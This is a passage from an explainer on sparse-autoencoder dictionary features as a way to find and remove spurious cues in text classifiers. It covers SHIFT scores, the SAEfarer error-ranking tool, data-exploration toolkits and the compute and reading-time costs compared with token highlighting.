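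Features should have a clearer advantage when the cue is not a word. Karvonen and colleagues also used Amazon reviews, where the two things to separate are the product category and whether the review is favorable. No short list of words captures either one. They replaced the human judge with a language model and scored each dictionary by

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − original accuracy).

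For the gender experiment, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for SHIFT without retraining and 0.44 for neurons. Removing features also improved classifiers on the reviews, but no one seems to have run the commenter's suggested comparison of SHIFT with word deletion on this task.

The automated test also has limits. The language model's judgments agreed only moderately with the researchers' (a kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On Gemma 2 2B, the biased classifiers relied mainly on profession, so the researchers had to treat profession as the unwanted cue and gender as the intended one. A faster version, which *SAEBench* uses, selects features with a classifier trained to detect the unwanted cue, so it measures how cleanly a dictionary can remove a known cue, not whether the dictionary helps anyone find an unknown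 one.

### Ranking features by the errors they accompany

SAEfarer, the tool by Kerrigan and colleagues, ranks features by how often the model is wrong when they are active, which gives a person looking for unknown errors a place to start. The example model is a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Its dictionary has 6,144 features, eight of which are active at each token.

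For each feature, the tool collects every article in which at least one token activates it and counts how many have each combination of true and predicted labels. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the model labels 30 of them Business when they are Sci/Tech, the feature scores 15% for that error. Users can rank features by one specific error, by all wrong predictions of a label, or by errors of any kind.

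Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. They generally found the rankings helpful, but they had several requests and complaints:

- They wanted to read whole articles instead of snippets. Some apparent errors looked reasonable, and without the full text they could not tell whether the model or the official label was wrong.
- Most wanted to see all the features that are active on one text.
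- Some doubted the quality of the dictionaries, because certain features had no clear meaning or did not respond to test sentences as expected.

The second request shows a gap in the tool, because explaining one prediction requires seeing the features active in a single text. The third may partly reflect how much a feature's meaning depends on its activation strength. One feature responded to nuclear weapons when most active, but to international conflict in general at lower levels.

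A pilot this small is likely to reveal common problems with an interface. If a problem affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of five will run into it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But the study had no comparison group and did not count the real faults people found, so it cannot show whether features work better than highlighting or reading the misclassified articles. The participants also already knew about sparse autoencoders, unlike most people who would use such a tool.

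Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings show correlation, not causation. A feature for technology companies might accompany many errors because articles about those companies fall between Business and Sci/Tech, in which case removing the feature would not fix the errors. To find out, a user would have to suppress the feature and see whether the errors change.

### Patterns in the data and patterns in the model

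Dictionary features can also help people explore large collections of text. HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues, uses them to suggest plain-language hypotheses about how texts relate to a variable such as a label. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the method is meant to describe the data, not the behavior of a classifier.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a more general toolkit. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest activation of each of 65,536 features. To compare two collections, they calculate the difference in the share of documents in which each feature is active. They use Llama only to process the documents, which can come from any source, including other models.

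In movie descriptions with known genres, the features that differed most were usually related to the genre. One for romance was "Will they/won't they writing tropes", but one for musicals concerned developing a creative scenario, which has little to do with musicals. In another test, the researchers added a few texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed these combinations, while a language model asked to find correlations found them only with some orderings of the texts.

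The toolkit also showed that comments with offensive language in Civil Comments, one of the datasets in the hate-speech study, often mention race, gender or religion. A classifier trained on these comments might learn the same association. But the features describe how Llama represents the comments, so they do not show that another classifier uses the association. A classifier could also rely on a cue for which Llama's dictionary has no feature.

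Patterns in data are therefore best treated as hypotheses and tested on the model. Jiang and colleagues searched the public training data of the language model Tulu 3 for odd correlations and found that math prompts in a particular format lead the model to write "I hope it is correct". Anyone can verify this by changing the format and running the model again.

### What each kind of explanation costs

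Training dictionaries can take a lot of compute. The original SHIFT experiment used 16 dictionaries, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues later reached 90% accuracy on the same task with one TopK dictionary trained on 200 million tokens, 160 times less training data in total. In their tests with Gemma, the first tenth of training gave about 85% of the final score on average. But the retraining studies found that good scores can appear long before the features stop changing.

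| | Token highlighting | Dictionary features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | None | Train a dictionary and describe its features |
| Computing scores | One backward pass for gradients | About the same, once the dictionary exists |
| Reading | Each text separately | Each feature once, then its role in each text |
| After retraining the model | Nothing to redo | Check the dictionary, and perhaps train it again |

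Public dictionaries remove much of the initial work. SHIFT can use them when the classifier is a small component on top of an unchanged language model. If training changes the language model itself, as it usually does in medical coding, an existing dictionary may no longer fit.

Describing features adds more work. Jiang and colleagues' method shows a language model 20 phrases per feature, so describing 65,536 features takes about 1.3 million phrases. This can be worthwhile if people reuse the descriptions. In three comparisons of model outputs, the toolkit used between about an eighth and half as many tokens as language models that compared the texts directly. For a single classifier, describing only the features that matter, as in SHIFT, takes less work.

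People's time may cost more than computing. Reading the 67 features in the SHIFT experiment at two minutes each would take a little over two hours and cover the whole classifier. In the same time, a person could read 67 highlighted biographies at that pace, although a ranked list of the highest-scoring words would take only minutes. If that list reveals the cue, there is little reason to train a dictionary. Training one is more likely to be worthwhile when the words look harmless individually and the model still fails, or when many people will use the same dictionary.
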